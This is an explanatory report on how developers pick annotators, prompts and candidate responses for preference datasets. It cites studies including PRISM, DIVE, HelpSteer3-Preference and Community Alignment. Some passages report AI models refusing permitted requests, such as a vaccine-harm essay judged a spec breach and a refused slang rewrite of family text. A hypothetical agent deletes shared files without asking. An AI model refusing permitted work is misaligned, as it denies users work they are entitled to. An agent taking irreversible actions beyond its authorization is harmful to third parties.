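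Prolific could supply samples for the United Kingdom and the United States that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender, with a minimum of 300 people each. Kirk and colleagues only partly corrected the skew that remained on those axes. For other countries, they set up 33 separate national studies, used quotas to give each region of the world a similar number of places, and balanced each study by gender where they could. Without the quotas, Europe and North America would have filled most of the places. The census-matched samples still tilted the dataset toward two Western countries, and everyone in it speaks English. Community Alignment, a later dataset with about 3,500 annotators, covers only five countries. When Agarwal and colleagues wanted people to judge models trained on PLURAL, Prolific did not have enough participants in Malaysia or Zimbabwe.

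Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the 21 models depended on where the participants lived. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, a Mistral model rose seven in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. But rankings from random groups of 100 participants were also noisy, and the regional groups outside the West were small, so some of these shifts are probably due to chance.

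### Groups that differ, and individuals who are hard to predict

The best evidence that demographic groups judge AI output differently comes from ratings of images. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset in which people rated how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images together with their prompts. The researchers crossed two genders, three generations and five ethnic groups to make 30 cells, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. They used only two genders because they could not recruit enough people of other genders through Prolific to fill the cells. Each person rated about 50 images, so every image received ratings from 20 to 30 of the cells.

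Each added axis multiplies the cost of recruiting the same number of people for every cell. Participants received $22.50 each, so 24 people in each of 30 cells cost about $16,000 in payments alone. Adding religion, with four categories, would raise the number of cells to 120 and the payments to about $65,000.

Women tended to see more harm than men. The probability that a randomly chosen woman gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen man is 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The equivalent figure was 0.57 for Black and white raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest generations. The generational difference is statistically significant in a dataset of this size but hardly matters in practice. The gaps shrank when people rated how harmful others would find an image.

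Rastogi and colleagues also checked whether combining the axes was worthwhile. They divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a score above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The youngest generation scored 1.04 and Black raters 1.12, but young Black raters scored almost 1.4. No combination of age and gender stood out. For these images, a developer would therefore have lost very little by setting separate quotas for age and gender, but more by setting separate quotas for age and ethnicity.

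Two features of DIVE limit how far its results carry over to preference datasets. People rated harm on a scale instead of choosing between two responses. The researchers also deliberately picked images on which earlier raters had disagreed, so differences between groups are probably larger than they would be on ordinary content.

Other evidence makes demographics look much weaker. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much information about a person helps predict that person's ratings. They trained a language model to predict the ratings under several conditions. One condition gave the model no information about the rater, another gave it all the available demographics, and a third gave it a value profile, a short list of the rater's apparent values that another language model wrote after reading some of their other ratings.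 The accuracies below are for raters the predicting model had not seen in training.

| Dataset | What people judged | No information | All demographics | Value profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US opinion-poll questions | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Whether comments are hateful | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| DICES | Whether chatbot conversations are toxic | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% |
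| PRISM | Which chatbot response is better | 56.6% | 58.6% | 60.4% |

Demographics helped a lot with opinion polls but hardly at all with hate speech or toxicity. PRISM is the only one of these datasets that records choices between chatbot responses, but its results are the least certain. Its margins of error are close to two points, so the differences in its row could be due to chance.

Even on opinion polls, nearly all the benefit came from people's politics. Ideology alone raised accuracy to 59.2 percent and party to 57.1. Religion raised it to 53.7, race to 52.5, and sex and education to 52.1 each. Ideology is a stated value, though pollsters list it with demographics. Sex and education, two of PLURAL's three axes, were among the weakest tested on American politics. The comparison did not include age. Sex and education may do better across 92 countries and a wider range of questions,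 but a developer building a dataset about American politics should not copy PLURAL's choice.

A third study found almost no differences between demographic groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), 550 people chose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to a frightened team that she is frightened too. Ten people judged each dilemma. The study measured how often each group chose the action that showed a given trait. Men chose the empathetic action 43 percent of the time and women 41 percent. Americans and English people both chose it 42 percent of the time. People under 35 chose it most often, and the largest gap between age groups was 6 points.

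These averages could hide disagreement on individual dilemmas. Women might favour the empathetic action more than men in half the dilemmas and less in the other half, leaving the averages equal. About 93 percent of the ratings came from the United States or England, so the study provides little evidence about differences between countries. It does suggest that for ordinary personal advice in those two countries, a sample somewhat unbalanced on age or gender will still give roughly accurate average ratings.

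### How much a skewed sample matters

The studies of images and of individual predictions are compatible, because groups can differ on average even when knowing a person's group does little to predict that person's ratings. Sorensen and colleagues' measure of information quantifies how much it helps. For each rating, they took the negative logarithm of the probability that the predicting model had given to the rater's actual answer. The average of these values is the model's loss, and the usable information in an axis is how much the loss falls when the model is told where the rater falls on that axis.

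On opinion polls, ideology lowered the loss by 0.091 and sex by 0.002. If a population of two equal-sized groups chooses between responses A and B, a reduction of 0.091 corresponds to one group preferring A by 71 to 29 and the other preferring B by the same margin. A reduction of 0.002 corresponds to opposing margins of about 53 to 47.

What matters for a reward model is how far an unbalanced sample moves A's overall win rate. Without weighting, that takes one multiplication:

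shift = (group's share of sample − its share of population) × (group's support for A − everyone else's support)

Suppose one of the two groups makes up 80 percent of the annotators instead of 50. If A's win rate is 71 percent in one group and 29 percent in the other, its overall win rate is wrong by 0.3 × 0.42, or about 13 points. If the rates are 53 and 47 percent, the error is 0.3 × 0.06, or about 2 points. The error is small if the pool is nearly balanced or the groups nearly agree, so quotas are most valuable where the annotators are unrepresentative and the groups disagree. A developer should estimate both the imbalance and the disagreement before spending money on an axis.

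### Values as an axis

If values predict choices better than demographics do, a developer might want to recruit by values directly. In Sorensen and colleagues' results on hate speech, the predicting model reached 71.6 percent accuracy when given a single example of how a person had rated something else, compared with 70.7 percent when given 18 facts about the person's background and habits. A developer is therefore likely to learn more about an annotator from a few trial ratings than from a long demographic questionnaire.

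The researchers also sorted raters into clusters, each with a single shared value profile. On the toxicity data, two clusters kept 60 percent of the usable information. People in one had a high tolerance for offensive language, and people in the other reacted strongly to hostility. When the researchers used four clusters, age, gender, race, education and country were distributed almost evenly across them, so no demographic quota could have balanced the clusters. On the opinion polls, by contrast, the clusters largely matched the division between liberals and conservatives, although the model was not given anyone's ideology.

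But a value profile has an advantage in this comparison, because it is built from the same person's ratings on the same task. "High tolerance for offensive language" nearly describes how someone uses a toxicity scale, and it may not predict their preferences in a dataset about financial advice. The profile is also unavailable when recruitment begins. A developer would have to give, say, 1,000 people ten trial comparisons each, group the people by their choices, and invite people back from each group in the desired proportions.

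Nobody knows what those proportions should be, because there is no census of tolerance for offensive language. The developer could aim for coverage by recruiting equal numbers from each cluster, but could not claim to match a population. Proportions are easier to find for political ideology, since national polls measure it regularly, and the Integrated Values Survey provides similar benchmarks for the questions it asks. There is also a privacy problem, because people who are willing to state their age may not want a company to infer and record their values.

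Asking people directly about their values is simpler than inferring them, but their answers may not match their choices. Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how important it was that an AI model be factual, creative, safe and so on. Afterwards, they rated how much these qualities had mattered in their choice of the best response. The two sets of ratings correlated only weakly. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may be responsible. Until the cause is known, a developer should check any values questionnaire against trial choices before using it to set quotas.

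### Experts and crowdworkers

Expertise is the obvious axis when annotators supply evidence about facts, but it is less clear how much it matters in a general preference dataset. MultiPref (Miranda et al., 2024) helps test this because two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened domain experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared a pool of crowdworkers with a pool of experts. To avoid having to settle disagreements within a pool, it focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The pools gave different labels on 23.6 percent of these, including cases where only one pool called a tie, and picked opposite winners on 9.2 percent.

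Expertise may not explain why hiring experts would appear to reverse about one label in eleven, because some reversals would happen even if expertise made no difference. Suppose every annotator, expert or not, independently has an 80 percent chance of choosing A. Two annotators both choose A with probability 0.64 and both choose B with probability 0.04. Among comparisons where both pairs are unanimous, they conflict in (2 × 0.64 × 0.04) / 0.68² = 11 percent of cases. Jha doesn't report how often two pairs of crowdworkers contradict each other, so ordinary inconsistency could account for most of his figure. The experts themselves disagreed on 50.1 percent of all comparisons, which is evidence against the idea that they share knowledge the crowd lacks.

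Jha found better evidence that the pools differ when he had three language models judge a sample of the same comparisons. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. He wonders whether the models had learned crowdworkers' tastes from their training data, but he had no way to check. A developer who hires a few experts and uses a language model to label the remaining comparisons may end up with labels closer to the crowdworkers' than to the experts'.

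The choice of pool did not affect the ranking of the six models in MultiPref. Jha warns against relying on this result, since he estimates that with ten models there would be an 86 percent chance of at least one changing places. A reward model also learns from individual comparisons rather than from a ranking, so errors that cancel out in the ranking could still affect it, though Jha did not train any reward models to test this.

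He repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, a benchmark whose authors and recruited experts had judged some of the same items. When each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5 percent of the time. The same caution about chance applies, but the result matters to developers who want annotators to judge as they would. Expert credentials don't guarantee that agreement, which is a reason to select annotators by their labels on test items, as InstructGPT's developers did.

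Expertise is best treated as an axis only for prompts that require it, since a quota of pharmacists doesn't improve comparisons of wedding speeches. Recruiting experts also means checking qualifications in each subject, and the people who pass are likely to be more educated and better paid than the public. A developer who used experts for every prompt would unintentionally skew the sample by education and income.

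### Axes that fairness requires

Kirk and colleagues ran an experiment that shows what prediction and averages can miss. They imagined letting a group of PRISM participants pick one language model for everyone. They drew groups at random from the census-matched samples, let each group choose the model it had rated highest on average, and measured how satisfied various parts of the population would be with that model. Some groups were representative draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others were 100 men, 100 white people, or 100 people aged 45 or over.

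Larger representative groups generally chose better than smaller ones, and groups drawn from one part of the population tended to choose models that suited people outside it less well. In the American sample, an all-male group did worse for the population than a representative group of the same size, but an all-white group did better. A group of 100 white people was at least as likely as a representative group of 100 to reach any given level of average satisfaction, though its choices left non-white people worse off.

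A developer who cared only about average satisfaction would have a reason to recruit only white annotators. Few people would accept that, because the people who would be worse off had no say in the decision. That objection doesn't depend on how well ethnicity predicts preferences. There was also no model that could please nearly everyone. Even the most popular one came first only 45 percent of the time when participants saw it beside three others.

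DIVE gives a more concrete example of what a group can contribute. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety reviews with five raters per image. Among the 450 images classed as possible cases of bias, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 that a panel of raters from outside the group would have passed. That is about 6 percent, too little to make ethnicity a strong predictor of ratings. But these may be the images that a reviewer from outside the group would not recognise as insulting.

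Sorensen and colleagues object to demographic axes on grounds of fairness. People don't choose their ethnicity or where they were born, but they can reflect on their values and endorse them. It may therefore be more respectful to represent people by what they believe than by a category they were born into. This is a good reason not to assume that a Black annotator speaks for Black people, but a weaker reason to drop ethnicity from the recruitment plan, because leaving people out for something they didn't choose is a standard example of unfairness. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers still need demographic data to check for disparities and ensure representation.

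Kirk and colleagues go further and treat participation as a matter of justice, whatever it does for the model. On this view, meeting a quota is only a start. They concede that this kind of participation is thin, since annotators don't usually share in the profits and have no guarantee that anyone will act on what they say.

A developer can't set quotas for every group with a reasonable claim to representation, so it helps to separate the axes used for recruitment from those that are only recorded. A quota requires enough people in every cell, while recording an axis takes one more question on a form. PRISM participants could describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed list works in every country, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories afterwards. Free-text answers can't be used to set quotas in advance, but they let someone look later for a group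 that nobody thought to recruit, provided the dataset records which annotator made each choice.

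## Choosing axes for the situations in the prompts

Annotators can only state preferences about the situations in the prompts they see. If those prompts cover only recipes and Python questions, the reward model has to extrapolate to what people want when they ask about a dying parent or unpaid wages, even if the panel of annotators is perfectly balanced. There is also no census of situations to balance the prompts against.

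Developers get their prompt categories by sorting the logs of an existing assistant, writing a list in advance, using a model to group a pool of prompts, or constructing situations in which two principles conflict. Most datasets combine several of these methods.

### Categories from usage logs

OpenAI took most of the prompts for its 2022 InstructGPT project from a log of customer use. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI companies have published about their preference data, counts about 41,000 prompts from customers and 10,000 from hired labelers. The customers had mostly typed theirs into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI removed duplicates and personal information. It also limited how many prompts any one user could supply, which moved the dataset part of the way from weighting prompts equally to weighting people equally.

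A log provides axes only after someone has sorted it. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues sorted ChatGPT messages by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 percent. A United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, puts practical guidance at 29 percent as of June 2025 and the other two at 24 percent each.

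A developer could copy these shares, but another company's log would give very different ones. Computer programming accounts for 4.2 percent of ChatGPT messages in UNU's summary. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reported that coding was the most common use of Claude.ai, with tasks from computer and mathematical occupations making up 35 percent of conversations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons, of which 8,857 (21.9 percent) are about code. Matching ChatGPT's share would have required about 1,700 coding comparisons, and matching Claude.ai's about 14,200.

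Some of this gap comes from what each company counts. The ChatGPT figure is a share of messages, while the Claude.ai figure is a share of conversations, and Anthropic's occupational category includes mathematics. In *Signals individual data* (2026), a regularly updated page of usage figures, OpenAI warns that its data leave out business accounts and its coding tool Codex, and so probably understate technical use.

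Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, made a cleaner comparison by applying OpenAI's categories to WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to a chatbot in exchange for letting researchers record them. The first two columns below give their figures. The last column shows WildChat reweighted to match ChatGPT's mix of work and non-work chats, as a developer might do after noticing that WildChat has too many work chats.

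| Category | ChatGPT worldwide | WildChat, Australian users | WildChat, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-related | 37.3% | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Writing | 28.1% | 33.2% | 30.0% |
| Practical guidance | 28.8% | 14.7% | 12.0% |
| Self-expression | 7.5% | 16.7% | 26.1% |

Correcting a dataset of prompts on one axis can make it worse on another. Giving non-work conversations more weight brings writing closer to its share in ChatGPT but moves the other two topics further from theirs. Self-expression, which includes chitchat and personal reflection, makes up 41 percent of the Australian users' non-work conversations, so the reweighting inflates it.

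Ma and colleagues caution against treating these differences as facts about Australians. Persian accounts for 11.3 percent of the Australian conversations and Yoruba for 3.1 percent, far above either language's share of the country's population. A few heavy users, or people routing their connections through Australia, may have greatly affected the figures.

Worldwide shares also hide differences between countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with Chatterji and colleagues' paper but is a separate study, compared conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health and wellness led personal use in all four. After that, Nigerians used ChatGPT for creative writing and current affairs, Pakistanis for religious questions and translation between Urdu and English, and Brazilians for self-reflection. A developer who sampled by topic alone could match the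 worldwide share of religious questions without including any from Pakistan.

Logs also go out of date as users find new uses. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that within six months of signing up, users had doubled the number of different tasks they had tried. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) began with a narrow set of uses and gradually moved to more sensitive ones, including health and mental health. A log made up mostly of new users' conversations will therefore contain too few of those in which a bad answer does the most harm.

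Emergencies are rare even in a current log. If one prompt in 100,000 comes from someone in the middle of an overdose, a random sample of 40,000 prompts, about the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, has a two in three chance of containing none. A log also has no prompts from people who don't use the product, and published figures can leave out some people who do. OpenAI's 2026 statistics on tasks and languages exclude users under 18, so a developer who copied them would have no information about what teenagers under 18 ask.

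### Lists written in advance

A developer who chooses the categories before collecting prompts can include overdoses even if no user has written about one. Anthropic's early RLHF work used two categories, helpfulness and harmlessness. As Chalkidis describes it, crowdworkers wrote their own messages for both. For the helpfulness data, they asked for assistance and chose the better response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. Because Anthropic kept the two sets separate, it could adjust the weight given to each afterwards. Meta divided its data for Llama 2 in much the same way, and PRISM's categories were unguided, values-guided and controversy-guided conversations.

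With only two categories, the crowdworkers' imagination determined which prompts each one contained. Someone paid to make a chatbot misbehave writes differently from someone planning a crime, or from a worried parent asking which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The parent's question sounds harmful but deserves a helpful answer, so it has no obvious place in either category. For Llama 3, Meta's team experimented with the proportions of adversarial, helpful and "borderline" examples, which fall between the other two.

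HelpSteer3-Preference has four subsets: General (46.0 percent), Code (21.9), Multilingual (19.9) and science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM, 12.2). Wang and colleagues drew the General and STEM prompts from WildChat, stratifying by topic and complexity. They drew the Code and Multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users volunteered, and stratified the Code prompts by programming language and the Multilingual prompts by natural language.

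The categories also determined who did the labelling. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, Code annotators had worked as software engineers, and Multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language. If a chemistry question in Korean goes to the Multilingual annotators, they may not know any chemistry. A developer who wants both skills has to combine the two axes and recruit annotators for each combination of subject and language.

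The languages in HelpSteer3-Preference show how a written list can have the same gaps as an old log. Wang and colleagues matched the languages' proportions to those in ShareGPT, whose chats date from before April 2023. Chinese makes up 30.2 percent of the Multilingual subset. Spanish makes up 10.1 percent of the subset and 2 percent of the whole dataset. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly used a language other than English, and OpenAI lists Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic as the most common of these languages. The dataset's 13 languages don't include Arabic.

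Filters shape the situations in a dataset as much as categories do, because removing a kind of prompt gives it a share of zero. Wang and colleagues removed prompts and responses with harmful or illegal content, so the dataset can't show how people want an assistant to handle them. They also removed comparisons that divided the annotators. Three to five people rated each comparison from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if these still differed by more than two points. If four people rated a pair of answers about abortion −2, −2, 2 and 2, any three of their ratings would differ by four points, so the researchers would drop the comparison. This filter would remove the prompts most useful to a developer who wants to know what the public thinks about contested questions.

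Unlike a log, a list shows which categories are empty. Ma and colleagues matched the work-related conversations to O*NET, a US government classification of occupations, at a level with 332 activities. Only 249 appeared, so a developer could look through the other 83 and decide whether any mattered. But the largest single category was "unclear", with 18.7 percent of the labelled conversations, so a list designed to describe jobs doesn't fit everything people do with a chatbot, even at work.

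People who write a list of topics also decide which differences to overlook. OpenAI's topics don't distinguish between jurisdictions, although the right answer to a question about a faulty car depends on the country's consumer law. Ma and colleagues found 1,288 conversations, or 3.4 percent, that explicitly involved Australian institutions, laws, companies or culture. They read 100 of these and wrote ten new categories to fit what they found. Twelve conversations were about immigration and 35 about healthcare. These numbers are small, but someone writing a worldwide list of topics would probably not have given these conversations their own categories.

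### Tags and clusters found by a model

When there are too many conversations for people to read, a model can read and label them instead. Alibaba's team used a model this way when it developed Qwen 2. According to Chalkidis, the team tagged a large collection of instructions with a model that wasn't limited to a fixed set of labels. They scored each instruction for the diversity of its tags, its richness of meaning, its complexity and the completeness of its intent, then selected a representative set and made some of the instructions more complex. It is unclear from Alibaba's report whether this procedure supplied the prompts for preference data or only for other stages of training.

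A tagger can find categories that nobody thought of, but only if the collection already contains prompts that belong to them. Even then, selecting for richness and complexity is likely to exclude a prompt such as "I took the whole bottle", which is five words long and would probably get one or two tags.

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts of several open preference datasets into twelve task categories. Information seeking was the largest category in every dataset. It made up 51 percent of HelpSteer (an ancestor of HelpSteer3-Preference), 49 percent of UltraFeedback, 38 percent of TuluDPO (from the open Tulu 3 project) and 37 percent of ORPO. Mathematics came second, with 29 percent of ORPO and 17 percent of TuluDPO. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up only 2 to 6 percent.

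A quarter of ChatGPT messages involve writing and very few involve mathematics, so these datasets don't resemble ordinary use. They may be closer to what benchmarks test. Djuhera and colleagues built a mixture called UltraMix by keeping well-formed prompts from categories with "high utility", and it outperformed TuluDPO on key benchmarks with 30 percent less data. That is a good result for a developer who wants high benchmark scores. But the researchers treated vague and underspecified prompts as low quality, and real users write many of them. A dataset without such prompts offers few chances to learn whether people prefer a clarifying question or a guess.

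Many open mixtures combine existing datasets and keep those datasets' categories. Wang and colleagues describe Skywork-Preference as such a combination, and its sources include HelpSteer2 and WildGuard. Labelling every prompt with the same model at least lets a developer see what the combined dataset contains.

Those labels are least reliable for rare categories. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 mentions self-harm, and a tagger catches 90 percent of these but also wrongly tags 1 percent of the rest. In 100,000 prompts, it will tag 90 correctly and 999 incorrectly, so only about 8 percent of the prompts in the self-harm stratum will actually mention it. Someone needs to check a rare stratum by hand before treating it as covered.

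A developer can also choose a varied set of prompts without naming any categories. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar content are close together. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used greedy k-center selection, which starts with a random prompt and keeps adding whichever one is farthest from all those already chosen. It stops when the next prompt would be within a set distance of one already chosen.

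This method covers the range of prompts without preserving their proportions, because it keeps only a few prompts from a crowded region of near-identical ones but still keeps isolated prompts. However, distance between embeddings mostly reflects subject matter. A question about a safe dose of paracetamol for an adult is probably very close to the same question about a baby, so the method might keep only one of them, although confusing the two could be fatal.

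### Situations that make principles conflict

Zhang and colleagues needed varied prompts to test model specifications such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Each principle in a specification usually sounds reasonable on its own, but problems appear when a request brings two principles into conflict. A collection of everyday prompts may contain few such requests, so the researchers generated their own.

Researchers began with 3,307 values that an earlier study had identified in Claude's conversations with users, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs and asked language models to write, for each pair, a request that no answer could fully satisfy. One request was for a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs. The assistant has to choose between following the instructions and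 giving the business sound advice.

The first drafts were often too mild to force a choice, so the researchers had the models write two more versions of each request, in which the user already leaned toward one value or the other. After they discarded refusals and incomplete texts, more than 410,000 scenarios remained.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the requests. For each one, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and placed every response on the scale. The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the models' positions, taken for whichever of the two values divided them more:

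D = max over the two values of SD(r₁, …, r₁₂)

Here r₁ to r₁₂ are the positions of the twelve responses. The researchers treated a score of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. If six models are at 5 and six at 2, the score is 1.5. If eleven models share a position, the score reaches the threshold only when they are at one end of the scale and the twelfth is at the other, so the measure mainly detects splits between groups of models.

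At least two models disagreed significantly on more than 220,000 of roughly 300,000 sufficiently distinct scenarios, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000. To test whether this disagreement pointed to faults in a specification, Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec. All five failed the check in 1.1 percent of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1 percent of scenarios where they disagreed strongly. The rate was 0.7 percent at the lowest level of disagreement and 9.7 percent at the highest. If five models try different approaches and all of them break the rules, the rules may not allow any acceptable answer.

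The checks were uncertain, because any two of the three language models used as judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in Gen Z slang, and the assistant declined. One judge approved the refusal as a proper way of pushing back, while another rejected it on the grounds that the user was entitled to have her own family's text rewritten. Cases like this are good candidates for human annotation because the written rules don't settle them.

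Disagreement between models won't reveal every gap. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges found that this broke the Model Spec's rule about presenting any point of view, but a search for disagreement would have missed this request because the models all behaved alike. Annotators might be just as divided about it as about requests that split the models.

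The scenarios also have gaps. The 150,000 pairs of values used are less than 3 percent of the nearly 5.5 million possible pairs from the list of 3,307, and the list includes only values that Claude had already expressed. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that scenarios involving real biological and chemical dangers are underrepresented because safety measures blocked many attempts to generate them. Adding those scenarios would take human experts or a model without the same restrictions.

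The scenarios also don't show how often a conflict occurs in practice. A developer who trained a model only on them would have plenty of data on users who demand a one-sided answer but little on users who want a bus timetable. They work better as a supplement to everyday prompts, in the parts of the dataset where the developer needs to know which of two values people put first.

### From single answers to long tasks

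All these ways of choosing axes developed around conversations, in which a person asks for something and decides what to do with the answer. An agent, a system that carries out a task by taking actions, can do damage before anyone reads its output. The topic of the request is a poor indicator of that risk.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive. Response A deletes every file that nobody has opened for three years. Response B moves the files to an archive and asks their owners what to keep. In a usage log, both belong under solving computer problems. Which one people prefer is likely to depend on three features of the situation that a list of topics leaves out:

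- **Reversibility** is whether someone can undo the action, and at what cost. If the drive has a backup, A is merely hasty.
- **Permissions** are what the agent is able to do and what the user has authorized. An administrator can reasonably order a deletion that an intern can't.
- **Third parties** are people whom the action affects but who gave no instructions, such as colleagues with files on the drive.

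Three axes with two strata each divide the same request into eight cells. If every prompt in the dataset describes a backed-up drive that belongs only to the user, annotators may sensibly prefer response A for its speed. The choices used to train the reward model would then contain no evidence that the answer should change when the files belong to someone else.

In a chat dataset, these features hardly need to vary, since the assistant produces only text. In an agent dataset, the developer has to build them into the prompt, and annotators have to be able to see them, which may be difficult when the relevant fact is somewhere in a long record of earlier steps. HelpSteer3-Preference limits the preceding conversation to 2,000 words, which is reasonable for chat but would cut off much of a day's work by a coding agent. A developer could instead stop the agent just before a consequential action,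 summarize what has happened, and ask annotators to compare possible next steps, but whoever writes the summary would decide which facts the annotators see.

Long tasks also make usage shares harder to interpret. Anthropic explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, splits a job into many smaller calls to the model, and its index labels each call as a separate task. Suppose 100 people each ask one question about cooking while an agent makes 200 calls to fix a single program. Coding is 67 percent of the calls but only 1 percent of the jobs. As coding moved from Claude.ai to Claude Code, the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24 to 19 percent of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026. A developer who sampled only Claude.ai would have mistaken part of this change for a decline in the importance of coding. In the June edition of the index, Anthropic introduced a classifier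 that labels what each conversation produced. Counting finished products would avoid some of the double counting, but it would treat deleting a folder that has a backup the same as deleting one that doesn't.

### What developers disclose about their prompts

Lambert points out that the prompts determine which topics a model is trained on, so outsiders need to know how a developer chose them. Chalkidis looked for this information in the documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, published between 2022 and 2025. He concluded that prompt selection was "overall under-documented".

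Developers disclosed the most about their prompts in the early projects. OpenAI described the customer prompts behind InstructGPT, while Anthropic and Meta said their annotators wrote the prompts themselves. Chalkidis found nothing further about how OpenAI selected prompts for GPT-4 and its successors, and Anthropic's later documents added nothing. Google wrote that it chose prompts for Gemini 1.5 while "striving for coverage of safety policies and use cases", but didn't list the use cases, and it gave no information for its Gemma models. Meta said it used classifiers to help select "high-quality prompts" for Llama 4. Alibaba's account of tagging was the most detailed of the later ones.

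Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline. Companies may want to protect a competitive advantage, and their reports now focus on reasoning and other new abilities. Companies also rely more on data generated by models, though someone still has to choose the prompts used to generate it.

Open projects only partly make up for this. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names the HelpSteer series as the largest recent human datasets released for models. Researchers also have trouble comparing a dataset with real use. In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic notes that the analyses AI companies publish often answer the companies' own questions, while public collections of chats lean toward casual use. In its pilot, three outside research groups designed studies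 of Claude usage, and Anthropic collected the data for them.

A company can disclose what its prompts cover without publishing the prompts, which may contain private information. Wang and colleagues list the sources of their prompts, the dates when collection ended, the filters they applied, and the share of each subset and language. That is enough for readers to notice that Arabic is missing, or that the dataset contains nothing about illegal requests. People outside OpenAI could not check the data behind GPT-5 for similar gaps.

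## Choosing axes for the behaviours shown in the candidate responses

Suppose a bereaved user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want the assistant to draw on their faith, and others would want comfort without religion. But if all the candidate responses give secular advice about taking time to heal, people who wanted a religious response can only choose by other qualities, such as warmth or length, and the dataset will record that choice as their preference.

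*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why varied annotators and prompts are not enough. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who stress-tested model specifications.) The paper introduced Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta whose candidate responses were deliberately made to differ.

To measure annotators' preferences about each behaviour the dataset should teach, a developer needs responses to the same prompt to differ in that behaviour often enough. If half the prompts get only religious responses and the other half only secular ones, no annotator ever chooses between the two. The developer can check how often responses differ before paying anyone to label the data.

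### Why the researchers chose two dimensions of values

To find out how much variety ordinary candidate responses lack, the researchers needed axes on which people were known to differ. They took two from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, whose map of the world's cultures also guided the choice of countries for PLURAL:

- **Traditional versus secular-rational values.** Traditional values emphasize religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give more weight to reason, individual autonomy and social change.
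- **Survival versus self-expression values.** Survival values put economic and physical security first. Self-expression values favour tolerance, diversity and a say in public decisions.

Both dimensions come from factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated answers. According to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011), Inglehart found in 1997 that two dimensions accounted for over half of the variation between countries in more than twenty survey variables.

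Zhang and colleagues reason that a preference dataset should at least be able to reveal preferences on divisions as broad and well documented as the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, so a failure here would be serious. They don't claim that these dimensions cover all human values. They also ran an exploratory study with about 200 people in each of five countries. Participants judged responses that varied on these two dimensions, on individualism versus collectivism, or on views of gender and family, then wrote their own ideal answers to four more prompts. The Inglehart-Welzel dimensions distinguished people's preferences best, though the researchers accept that they may have missed other dimensions.

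One objection is that the dimensions come from national-level indicators, as *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes, so an axis that separates Sweden from Zimbabwe may not separate two neighbours in Ohio. In the main survey, however, people within each country varied widely, while the dimensions did not explain differences between countries on everyday prompts.

### What 15,000 people chose and what 21 models wrote

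For that survey, YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matching each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and also on race in the United States. The researchers prepared 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for help with a wedding toast. 70 percent of the response sets varied on one of the two dimensions. Each participant saw 20 prompts with four responses each. Two responses took opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

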